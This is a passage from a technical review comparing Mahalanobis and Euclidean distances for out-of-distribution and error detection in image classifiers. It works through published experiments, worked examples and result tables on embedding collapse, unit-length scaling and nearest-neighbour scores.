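Ren and colleagues did not measure a Euclidean score, but one of their simulations helps predict when it would have done better than Mahalanobis distance. The simulation has 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two classes have means at −1 and 1 in the first dimension, the OOD inputs are centred at −3 and 3, and the other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for all inputs. The OOD inputs are typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first dimension, yet Mahalanobis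 distance reaches an AUROC of only 83.13%, compared with 100% for relative Mahalanobis distance.

All the variances in this simulation are equal, so Euclidean distance ranks the inputs the same way as Mahalanobis distance and fails equally. Making the standard deviation of the 1,023 uninformative dimensions a fifth as large raises the Euclidean AUROC to almost 100%, and making it five times as large lowers the AUROC to about 52%. Mahalanobis distance stays at 83% in both cases. In the CIFAR-100 network, the informative directions had the most variance, which favours Euclidean distance, so it may well have beaten plain Mahalanobis distance there. It is harder to guess whether it would also have beaten the relative version.

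### Where OOD inputs deviate

This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the low-variance directions separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but the two studies used different OOD inputs, which may deviate along different directions. A house number plausibly differs from photographs of animals and vehicles in features that hardly vary among those photographs. A CIFAR-10 truck image has much the same lighting, backgrounds and textures as the CIFAR-100 images, so it may differ from them mainly along directions that the network uses to tell classes apart.

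Results for the class-free Mahalanobis distance support this explanation. It matched the class-based version on house numbers, but Ren and colleagues found that it reached only 52.88% with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Positions relative to the individual class means evidently mattered for the nearer inputs. Relative Mahalanobis distance could therefore do badly on house numbers, since it cancels every direction that does not help separate the classes.

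However, whether inputs are near or far does not reliably predict which directions matter. Sehwag and colleagues' network, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images least along its high-variance directions. Ren and colleagues found the reverse on a similar pair of datasets. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance principal directions of each network. Some networks came close to their best FPR@95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, did best with mainly low-variance directions.

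Mahalanobis distance can even do better on the harder inputs. Müller and Hein point out that it did very well on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to contain no ImageNet objects, but worse than other methods on the simple far-OOD tests that accompany the dataset.

### Networks trained on a single kind of image

Reweighting the directions can't recover information that the network has discarded. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that networks discard information when all the training images come from one visual domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Features common to all the slides don't help to tell one tissue from another, so the usual training loss doesn't reward representing them, and weight decay discourages it. The embeddings therefore shrink towards the few directions that separate the classes, at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes.

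A linear model illustrates the mechanism. Let each input be $x = ya + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is a fixed direction, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes an embedding $Ax$ and classifies it with a weighted sum, and training penalizes large weights. If part of $A$ responds to directions perpendicular to $a$, it adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so training removes it. A foreign input displaced in one of those directions then gets the same embedding as an ordinary one. (This assumes that variation along $a$ is uncorrelated with variation in the other directions. Otherwise the network could use the others to cancel some of the noise.)

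The paper's main theorem concerns a Euclidean nearest-neighbour score $S$, the distance from an embedding to its $k$-th nearest training embedding. It relies on two assumptions. Outside the class directions, in-distribution and OOD embeddings alike have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$. Inside the class directions, the two groups differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem then states that

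$$W_1(S_{\text{in}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. The proof uses the fact that moving an embedding can't change its nearest-neighbour distance by more than the length of the move. Moving an OOD embedding onto an in-distribution one takes at most $\varepsilon$ inside the class directions and a short step outside them.

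The $4\tau^2$ is wrong because it bounds a change in squared distance, while the score is an unsquared distance. Suppose the training data fill the class directions so densely that in-distribution inputs score almost 0, and every OOD embedding lies 0.1 outside those directions. The OOD scores are then 0.1, but with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ the theorem's bound on the gap is only 0.04. Replacing $4\tau^2$ with $2\tau$ corrects the bound.

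A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't address the spread of the in-distribution scores. Whether a score detects OOD inputs depends on the gap relative to that spread. In the same example, the gap is tiny, but every OOD input scores higher than every in-distribution input, so the AUROC is 100%.

Mahalanobis distance could in principle magnify a tiny difference outside the class directions into a large one. Yang and colleagues reply that practical versions use shrinkage, here a constant $\lambda$ added to every eigenvalue. This limits the contribution of directions outside the class subspace to their squared deviation, about $\tau^2$, divided by $\lambda$. If $\tau^2$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when $\lambda = 0.1$ but 10,000 when $\lambda$ is one millionth. The argument therefore explains why Mahalanobis distance fails under strong shrinkage. Under weak shrinkage, the distance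 can still succeed if OOD inputs deviate more than in-distribution ones outside the class directions, as they did in the paper's own measurements for 38 of 40 combinations of dataset and held-out classes.

The experiments used eight single-domain datasets and a ResNet-50 with 2,048-dimensional embeddings. The OOD inputs came from other domains, including digits, textures, scenery and chest X-rays. The table gives FPR@95 before and after a repair described below. Yang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so each figure is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the variance is spread over.

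| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis, repaired | Nearest neighbour, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.7% | 31.5% | 0.9% | 17.9% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% | 31.4% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3% | 14.9% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.2% | 62.8% | 35.2% | 50.5% |
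| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 30.2% | 33.9% | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 14.5% | 31.8% | 17.9% | 29.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 46.5% | 60.4% | 33.9% | 40.4% |

In the first six networks, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as the theory predicts, but these networks were not consistently worse at detection. The kidney network had collapsed, yet it had the lowest Mahalanobis error. The rock network had hardly collapsed but had the second-highest error, which may be partly because it had only 1,245 training images, too few for a 2,048-dimensional covariance matrix to have an inverse.

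Yang and colleagues did not test Euclidean distance to class means. The closest substitute is the nearest-neighbour score, which did worse than Mahalanobis distance on all eight datasets before the repair. These results give no reason to expect that Euclidean distance would have avoided the failure.

The two scores were about equally poor on classes held out from the same domain, with an average FPR@95 of 70.1% for Mahalanobis and 70.3% for nearest neighbour. For a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls together embeddings of the same class, the nearest-neighbour score was much better on held-out classes, at 64.7% against 80.8% for Mahalanobis. But *Domain Feature Collapse*, an earlier paper from the same group (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), found almost no difference for this kind of training (61.5% and 62.3%), so the advantage may not be robust.

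The repair changes how the network is trained. A second network, DINOv2, which learned from a wide variety of images, computes an embedding of each training image. The method strips this embedding of the directions that separate the class means, leaving mostly information about style and domain. While learning to classify, the first network is also trained to predict this remainder from its own embedding. DINOv2 is needed only during training, and the method uses no OOD images.

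Yang and colleagues report that the repair cut the average Mahalanobis FPR@95 by 11.61 points, from 25.55% to 13.94%. Their results for individual datasets, shown in the table, average to a smaller reduction, from 22.5% to 15.6%, and FPR@95 rose slightly for yoga poses and waste. When the network being trained was already a DINOv2 model, the average fell by less than a point, perhaps because the network had little to learn from a copy of itself before training.

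*Domain Feature Collapse* had used a simpler remedy that keeps both networks. An unmodified DINOv2 first rejects images from other domains, and the trained classifier's embedding is then used to check the rest. Over ten datasets, this cut the FPR@95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% for the nearest-neighbour score and from 16.2% to 11.8% for Mahalanobis distance. Adding the filter to the nearest-neighbour score thus helped far more than switching to Mahalanobis distance. DINOv2 alone was not enough, because its own nearest-neighbour score had an FPR@95 of 79.7% on held-out classes.

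### Overlapping embeddings and irrelevant directions

The embeddings of a new class can also overlap those of a known one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD inputs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dog embeddings almost entirely covered the cat embeddings. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance.

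If the dog and cat embeddings had the same distribution in every direction, no score computed from them, including Euclidean distance, could separate the two. But a plot of two components can't show that the distributions match in every direction, and Li and colleagues report no Euclidean AUROC for this test.

To estimate how much of the problem no distance could solve, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings from four ImageNet networks to separate in-distribution from OOD examples. Even with labelled examples of both, it could not fully separate the harder OOD sets. They call its remaining error irreducible for any method based on the embeddings, which overstates the result. If OOD embeddings have the same mean as the training data but a wider spread, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while a distance may detect nearly all of them. This happens in the earlier 512-dimensional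 example, where 503 small variances rose by half.

A second test measured how much irrelevant directions hurt detection. Li and colleagues computed principal components from the in-distribution and OOD embeddings together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, so the embeddings contained useful information that the full distance had diluted. But no real system could choose the components this way, because the choice uses the OOD inputs. The choice also didn't transfer between OOD datasets. For a small vision transformer, the 32 components that improved detection of one set of new object classes worsened detection of textures and of photographs of wild species.

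Keeping only the leading components shifts weight towards high-variance directions, as Euclidean distance does. The ten-point gain is therefore weak evidence that Euclidean distance might have helped on some of these OOD sets. It is weak because the OOD inputs influenced the components and the distance within them was still Mahalanobis.

### Shrinking the variance within classes

Late in training, a classifier's embeddings often contract towards their class means, while the means spread out to equal distances from one another. Researchers call this neural collapse, and Yang and colleagues treat it as the extreme form of the loss they describe. Neural collapse poses a particular risk for Mahalanobis distance because small errors in near-zero variances can greatly change the score.

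The results for Ren and colleagues' DNA network are consistent with this account. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, its accuracy rose from 88.59% to 99.96% on the training data and also improved on test data. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% over the same steps, while the AUROC of the relative version improved. Ren and colleagues did not measure variance within classes, so collapse is only one possible cause.

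Tight classes can also be useful. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term to Mahalanobis distance that measures how much an input's distances to the classes vary. Under neural collapse, an in-distribution input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary widely.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the effect of contraction by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each embedding towards its class mean. The penalty raised classification accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average AUROC over three OOD sets from 94.83% to 93.66%. This drop of 1.17 points could be due to chance, because the comparison used only one training run of each kind, and the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points across five runs with the penalty. The OOD score came from a small network that was trained on examples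 of house numbers and noise and combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, so the AUROC doesn't measure the performance of Mahalanobis distance alone.

For an ordinary ResNet-18, Ray reports an average AUROC of 67.9% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 89.7% for a nearest-neighbour score based on the angle between embeddings. This is the largest deficit for Mahalanobis distance in any of these studies, but it may be specific to Ray's set-up. On house numbers alone, Ray measured an AUROC of 60.7% for Mahalanobis distance, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 93.9% with a similar network and the same two datasets. Ray did not test Euclidean distance, so the results don't show whether dropping the covariance matrix would have closed the gap.

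## Comparisons across many networks

Mahalanobis distance can work on one network and fail on another that is equally accurate. Müller and Hein measured plain Mahalanobis distance on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, using five OOD sets (NINCO, SSB-Hard, iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Textures). The average FPR@95 ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%, and a network's accuracy predicted it poorly. For example, two vision transformers started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. The slightly more accurate one (85.1% against 84.5%) wrongly accepted 54.2% of OOD images, while the other accepted 25.7%.

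### How embedding length distorts the distance

Müller and Hein traced much of this variation to the length of the embeddings (their distance from the origin). If a class is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared lengths of its embeddings average $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ and, in many dimensions, usually stay close to that value. For example, with 1,024 dimensions, variance 1 in each, and a class mean of length 32, about 95% of embeddings have lengths within 4% of 45. SwinV2-B has 87.1% accuracy but an FPR@95 of 58.2% on NINCO. Its embedding lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian model, both between classes and within them.

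A tied covariance works poorly when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose that two equally common classes have the same spread of angles, but the embeddings of class A are twice as long as those of class B. Deviations in class A are then twice as large, so the variance in every direction might be 4 for class A and 1 for class B, which gives a tied variance of 2.5. In 512 dimensions, squared Mahalanobis distances average 819 for class A and 205 for class B, and the threshold that rejects 5% of valid inputs is about 885. All the false alarms come from class A, while an OOD input near class B passes even at four times the squared distance of a typical member. Euclidean distance does no better, because the tied variance is the same in every direction and both distances therefore rank the inputs identically.

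To measure the mismatch in real networks, Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the tied variance, averaged over all directions of the whitened space. The typical (root-mean-square) difference was about 51% for SwinV2-B but only 22% for a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularization. Mahalanobis distance already worked well on the vision transformer.

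Length also directly affects each input's score. In most of the networks Müller and Hein examined, short embeddings had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was OOD. The detector rejected every OOD embedding from SwinV2-B when they doubled its length and accepted every one when they halved it. It even accepted an embedding of all zeros.

This happens because a high-dimensional class is mostly hollow. Typical members lie far from the mean, and the origin may be closer to the mean than they are. Let $m^2$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to a class mean, and let $e^2$ be an input's squared distance to the same mean. If the input's deviation is perpendicular to the mean in the whitened space, multiplying its embedding by $a$ changes the squared distance to

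$$(1-a)^2m^2 + a^2e^2$$

With 512 dimensions, the threshold is 566. If $m^2 = 300$ and $e^2 = 700$, the detector rejects the original input because its squared distance, 700, is above the threshold. At half the length the squared distance is 250, and at length zero it is 300, so the detector accepts both. At double the length it is 3,100, and the detector rejects the input again. Euclidean distance can fail in the same way, because the same formula holds with Euclidean lengths in place of Mahalanobis ones.

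### Scaling every embedding to length one

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, divides each embedding by its own length:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The class means and tied covariance then come from the scaled training embeddings, and new inputs get the same scaling. The network doesn't change. For SwinV2-B, the typical difference between class and tied variances fell from 51% to 35%. The false alarms also spread across more classes. At a 5% rejection rate, the rejected ImageNet test images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. If every class had the same chance of rejection, the number would be about 920.

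Scaling lowered the average FPR@95 on 41 of the 44 networks. The table shows the four largest gains, the smallest gain, and the three losses.

| Network | Accuracy | FPR@95, original length | FPR@95, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 87.5% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| ViT-B, "miil" recipe | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B, "augreg2" recipe | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
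| ViT-S, "augreg", ImageNet only | 78.8% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, "augreg" | 85.8% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The contrastive ResNet-50 is an outlier, and excluding it lowers the average gain from 7.6 points to about 6.6. Its training loss compares embeddings by angle, which leaves their lengths largely uncontrolled. Performance fell on the two larger "augreg" networks, which fits the explanation because their embedding lengths varied little to begin with.

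Length can also carry useful information, as it did for the ordinary ResNet-50. Scaling reduced this network's FPR@95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two near-OOD sets but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three far-OOD sets.

Synthetic images, such as plain black ones, tend to produce short embeddings, which explains why Mahalanobis distance sometimes misses them. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. Scaling reduced the failures from 10 to 0 for SwinV2-B and from 14 to 0 for a transformer pretrained with CLIP, but only from 16 to 15 for a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet.

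Scaling also has a theoretical drawback. Plain Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear map of the embeddings, as shown earlier. Unit-length scaling breaks this property, because a linear map can change the lengths of different embeddings by different factors. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have different Mahalanobis++ scores.

### Comparing the distances on equal terms

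Scaling changes Euclidean distance too. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one, separated by an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2u^\top v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

When embeddings are scaled to length one, squared Euclidean distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank inputs the same way. This ranking can differ sharply from the Euclidean ranking before scaling. Suppose a class mean is at (10, 0). The input (20, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 10 and the input (6, 8) at 8.9, so the first looks more suspect. After all three vectors are scaled to length one, the distances are 0 and 0.89, and the second looks more suspect.

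The identity needs a small correction for class means, because the average of several unit vectors is shorter than one unless they all coincide. The squared distance from a unit-length embedding to a class mean is

$$1 + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 - 2\lVert\mu_c\rVert\cos\theta$$

An input of length one at 60 degrees from two class means, with lengths 0.9 and 0.6, has squared Euclidean distances of 0.91 and 0.76 from them. Euclidean distance thus favours the looser class, which has the shorter mean, at wide angles. It matches cosine similarity exactly only if the means have equal lengths, which the engineer can ensure by rescaling them to length one.

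A fair comparison must scale the embeddings for both distances or for neither. Müller and Hein's results on NINCO show how much this matters. Besides the Mahalanobis scores, they tested the largest cosine similarity between an embedding and a set of reference vectors, one per class. If those vectors are the class means, this is a Euclidean score on unit-length vectors.

| Score on NINCO | Average FPR@95 over 44 networks |
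|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, original length | 53.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 53.1% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 42.9% |

Cosine similarity, the simpler, Euclidean-style score, beat unscaled Mahalanobis distance on 25 of the 44 networks and tied on one. When both scores used embeddings scaled to unit length, Mahalanobis distance won on 42 of the 44. The comparison doesn't include Euclidean distance on unscaled embeddings, so it can't show which distance is better without scaling.

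### Which properties of the embeddings matter

Length is only part of the explanation. Janiak and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested plain Mahalanobis distance on 22 pretrained vision networks. Some had learned from labels, others from matching images with captions, filling in hidden parts of images, or comparing altered copies of an image. With ImageNet as the training distribution and the same five OOD sets, the average FPR@95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%. DINOv2, with no fine-tuning on ImageNet, had the fourth-lowest error. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable across all networks and that a network's accuracy doesn't predict whether it works there.

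Unit-length scaling helped on 17 of the 21 networks for which Janiak and colleagues report it, but it lowered the average FPR@95 only from 40.4% to 37.6%, a smaller gain than in Müller and Hein's earlier study. The two studies also disagree about identical networks. For the same published version of EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, Müller and Hein measured an FPR@95 of 19.7% without scaling, while Janiak and colleagues measured 37.0%. The reported accuracies also differ (90.1% and 84.8%), so the studies probably prepared the images or the classifier differently. Comparisons between distance measures are therefore more reliable within one study than across studies.

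Janiak and colleagues also split Mahalanobis distance in a way that relates it directly to Euclidean distance. With $p_i$ as the share of an input's squared deviation that lies along principal direction $i$,

$$d_M^2 = d_E^2 \times W, \qquad W = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The factor $W$, called the stretch, depends on the direction of the deviation but not on its size. In the earlier two-dimensional example, P has a squared Euclidean distance of 20.25 and a stretch of 0.25, while Q has a squared Euclidean distance of 1 and a stretch of 25. Across the training distribution of these networks, the stretch usually fell as the squared Euclidean distance rose. Valid inputs with a large Euclidean distance tended to deviate along high-variance directions, so their low stretch partly offset that distance in the Mahalanobis calculation. Switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance is most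 likely to remove false alarms on these inputs.

To find out what distinguishes the good networks, they correlated detection error with many properties of the training embeddings. Two properties stood out in combination. The first is the within-class variance profile, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the tied covariance fall from largest to smallest. They measure this decay by fitting a straight line to $\log\lambda_i$ against $i$ and taking its slope $s$. For example, a slope of −0.006 over 768 directions makes the smallest eigenvalue about a hundredth of the largest.

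The second is local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. If points fill $m$ dimensions evenly, doubling the radius around one of them multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^m$. The estimate reverses this reasoning. With $r_j$ as the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour and $k = 50$,

$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

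averaged over the dataset. The product $m|s|$ tracked detection error across networks, with smaller values going with lower FPR@95. The slides by Janiak and colleagues give a correlation of about −0.85. The negative sign presumably comes from using $s$ itself, which is negative, instead of $|s|$.

A correlation of this size is useful, but the explanation for it is weak. Janiak and colleagues suggest that networks with a low local dimension need compact classes, which the researchers associate with a steep slope, while a high local dimension permits looser classes. If so, Mahalanobis distance should work better when the product is large, but in the data it works better when the product is small. Many of the networks also belong to the same few families, so they aren't independent evidence. The correlation concerns only how well Mahalanobis distance works, not whether it beats Euclidean distance.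 A flatter variance profile makes the two distances more alike, so some networks that suit Mahalanobis distance may also suit Euclidean distance.

The same two properties guide an adjustable version of length scaling:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The new length is $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. $\beta = 0$ leaves embeddings unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives them all length one. At $\beta = 0.5$, lengths of 16 and 100 become 4 and 10. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates the differences in length, and a $\beta$ above 1 reverses the order of the lengths. Janiak and colleagues tried $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and found that the best value varied widely with the network and the OOD set.

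An engineer can't choose $\beta$ using unknown OOD inputs, so they compute $m|s|$ from training data at each value of $\beta$ and pick the value with the most pronounced peak or trough. On 12 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average FPR@95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% at unit length and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The rule can also raise the error, as it did on EVA02-L, from 37.0% to 40.2%.

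The theory gives little guidance on whether to choose a peak or a trough. Across networks a small product is better, but within one network the rule usually picks the largest product. Janiak and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that the two properties, together with the curvature of the variance profile, track how much the scores of valid inputs vary. Even with weights fitted separately to each network, the median rank correlation was only 0.54. The evidence also comes only from image networks with ImageNet as the training distribution.

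### The spread of distances across classes

*MahaVar* combines the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. This variance is usually lower for an OOD input, which tends to be at a moderate distance from every class. Suppose two inputs have squared distances of (4, 10, 10, 10, 10) and (4, 5, 5, 5, 5) to five classes. The nearest-class rule gives them the same score, but the variance is 5.76 for the first and 0.16 for the second. *MahaVar* subtracts a multiple of this variance from the smallest distance, so the second input is rated more suspect.

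On ImageNet, averaged over three networks with unit-length embeddings, the extra term raised the AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64% and lowered FPR@95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The AUROC gain was about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B but 0.3 for ViT-B. ViT-B may have gained less because its 768 embedding dimensions are too few for 1,000 class means to lie at equal distances from one another. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.9%, so it cannot replace the distance. Setting the weight of the extra term also requires OOD images, and for ImageNet those came from OpenImages-O, one of the five test sets.

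The same experiments include a rare comparison of the two distances to class means on several large networks:

| Distance | AUROC, nearest class only | AUROC with variance term |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87.39% | 88.02% |
| Mahalanobis | 87.75% | 88.64% |

The variance term made more difference than the choice of distance. But the near-tie between the distances is weaker evidence about the covariance matrix than it seems, because the Mahalanobis distance in these tests was already partly Euclidean. *MahaVar* adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue to keep the matrix invertible. The total variance of unit-length embeddings can't exceed 1, so the average eigenvalue for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 dimensions, is at most 0.0005. Adding 0.001 is equivalent to shrinkage with $\alpha$ of at least 0.67, and $\alpha = 1$ would give the Euclidean ranking. The equivalent $\alpha$ is at least 0.51 for Swin-B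 and at least 0.43 for ViT-B.

This shrinkage may partly explain why two studies disagree about ResNet-50. Unit-length scaling reduced the network's FPR@95 from 83.9% to 45.1% in *MahaVar*, but Müller and Hein found a slight increase. The added constant probably has much less effect before scaling, when variances are larger, so the improvement in *MahaVar* may come from both scaling and shrinkage. The two studies may also have used different trained versions of the network.

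### Distances to individual training examples

The nearest-neighbour score uses Euclidean distance to individual training embeddings instead of class means. It needs no covariance matrix and no assumption about the shape of a class, but it requires storing training embeddings. For ImageNet, that can be more than a million vectors, compared with 1,000 class means.

Even where this nearest-neighbour score performs best, Euclidean distance to class means may not perform well, because the two can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. For example, if a class's training examples form two tight clusters on a line, at −5 and 5, the class mean is 0, where there are no examples. An input at 0 is at distance zero from the mean but about 5 from its nearest neighbour, while an input at 5 is 5 from the mean and almost zero from its nearest neighbour.

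The comparison also depends on whether the embeddings are scaled to unit length. The nearest-neighbour scores in *MahaVar* and in Müller and Hein's paper use unit-length embeddings, so they rank neighbours by angle. The nearest-neighbour score had a lower average FPR@95 than unscaled Mahalanobis distance on nine of the 44 networks, but on none of them when both methods used unit-length embeddings. *MahaVar* shows the same reversal on ResNet-50, where the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 80.5%. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 66.5% before scaling and 87.1% after.

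These results cast doubt on the 22-point lead that Ray reported for an angle-based nearest-neighbour score over plain Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10. Müller and Hein found that, for a ResNet-18 trained on the same data, scaling raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 86.9% to 91.7%, about the same as the nearest-neighbour score's 91.6%.

Nearest-neighbour scores sometimes outperform Mahalanobis distance in a like-for-like comparison. In *MahaVar*'s CIFAR-10 tests, the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 91.8%, one point above Mahalanobis distance on unit-length embeddings. That lead could come from dropping the covariance matrix or from using individual examples rather than class means. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing Euclidean distance to class means on the same embeddings.

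## Studies of misclassified inputs

The comparisons across many networks measured how well each distance detects out-of-distribution inputs, not how well it detects misclassified inputs from the classes the network was trained on.

### Errors between two class means

A classifier that picks the nearest class mean misclassifies an input that lies closer to another class's mean than to its own. The rejection rule then scores the input by its distance to the wrong mean. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the means are at 0 and 4 and the standard deviation is 1. A member of the class at 0 gets the wrong label if it lies beyond 2, and any such input below 6 is less than two standard deviations from the mean at 4.

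The distance still works fairly well in this example, with an error AUROC of about 90%. Most errors fall just past the midpoint, almost two standard deviations from the nearest mean, and few correctly labelled inputs lie that far out.

Adding dimensions that don't separate the classes makes distance worse at detecting misclassified inputs. Suppose the embedding has 512 dimensions with variance 1 in each, and the two class means differ only along the first. The classifier still mislabels 2.3% of inputs. The squared distance from these inputs to the nearest mean averages only 1.9 more than for correctly labelled inputs, while variation in the other 511 dimensions gives squared distances a standard deviation of about 32. The AUROC for detecting errors drops to 52% for both Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance.

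As in Ren and colleagues' simulation, only the Euclidean result depends on how much the uninformative directions vary. The Euclidean AUROC returns to almost 90% if the other 511 directions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and falls to 50% if they have a standard deviation of 10, while the Mahalanobis AUROC stays at 52%. So Euclidean distance should catch more errors than Mahalanobis distance in networks where the directions that separate the classes are also the ones that vary most within each class.

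### The gap between the two nearest means

The distance to the second-nearest mean supplies the missing information. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the nearest and second-nearest classes. If the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance and equally common, the formula for class probabilities given earlier implies

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid z)}{P(c_2\mid z)} = \tfrac12\left[d_M^2(z,c_2) - d_M^2(z,c_1)\right]$$

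A gap of zero between the squared distances means that the two classes are equally likely, and a gap of 6 means odds of about 20 to 1. A deviation that adds the same amount to both squared distances doesn't change the gap. In the 512-dimensional example, the 511 uninformative directions therefore have no effect on the gap, which detects errors with an AUROC of 96%.

The Euclidean gap also cancels shared deviations, but it measures position along the line between the two class means. The Mahalanobis gap measures position along $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, the direction that best separates two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In theory, this gives Mahalanobis distance a clear advantage when the score is the gap, but not when it is the smallest distance. If an output layer supplies the label, an engineer can compute the gap by subtracting the squared distance to the predicted class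 from the smallest squared distance to any other class. A negative gap means that the nearest class is not the one the output layer predicted.

Like softmax confidence, the gap can make a remote input look extremely safe. The input at −6, for example, has squared distances of 36 and 100, which give a gap of 64. A system that may receive both misclassified and OOD inputs would also need to use the smallest distance.

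Trust Score, an older method, also compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class. Heng and Soh (2025) note in *Know When to Abstain* that it has done poorly on high-dimensional images, so the idea won't necessarily work on real networks just because it works on Gaussian examples.

### *ShiftGuard*

Gogulapati tested the simpler score, which uses only the distance to the predicted class, on a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network labelled 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly, leaving 708 errors to detect.

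The distance in this test is a compromise between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. It divides each of the 512 coordinates by its standard deviation and then takes the Euclidean distance to the class mean, so it corrects for differences in scale but ignores correlations. Gogulapati computed the standard deviations from 931 correctly classified reference images from all classes together. A coordinate that separates the classes well therefore has a large standard deviation and gets less weight than it would under a tied covariance, which may have made errors harder to detect.

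The error AUROC was 0.9230 for softmax confidence and 0.8224 for distance. Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, reached 0.9233. Gogulapati resampled the test images and found a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.110 for the gap between softmax confidence and distance, so the choice of test images doesn't explain the gap. Real errors were still easier to detect than those in the Gaussian example. The misclassified images had an average scaled distance of 0.714, compared with 0.558 for correctly classified images.

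The table shows how many of the 708 errors the system accepts at each coverage. The last column gives the results for a logistic regression that combines softmax confidence, entropy and distance.

| Coverage | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Distance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

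At 90% coverage, the system rejects 1,000 images. These include 425 errors when it rejects by softmax confidence and 247 when it rejects by distance, while random rejection would remove about 71. By the accuracy identity, selective accuracy rises from 92.9% to 96.9% with softmax confidence and to 94.9% with distance.

Gogulapati also measured what share of images could be accepted using each score, with a statistical guarantee that no more than 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. With 1,000 calibration images, using entropy allowed 84.82% of the test images to be accepted, compared with 80.61% for the combination of all three signals and 61.96% for distance alone. The observed error rates were only 2.05%, 2.21% and 1.65%, respectively, because the guarantee is deliberately conservative.

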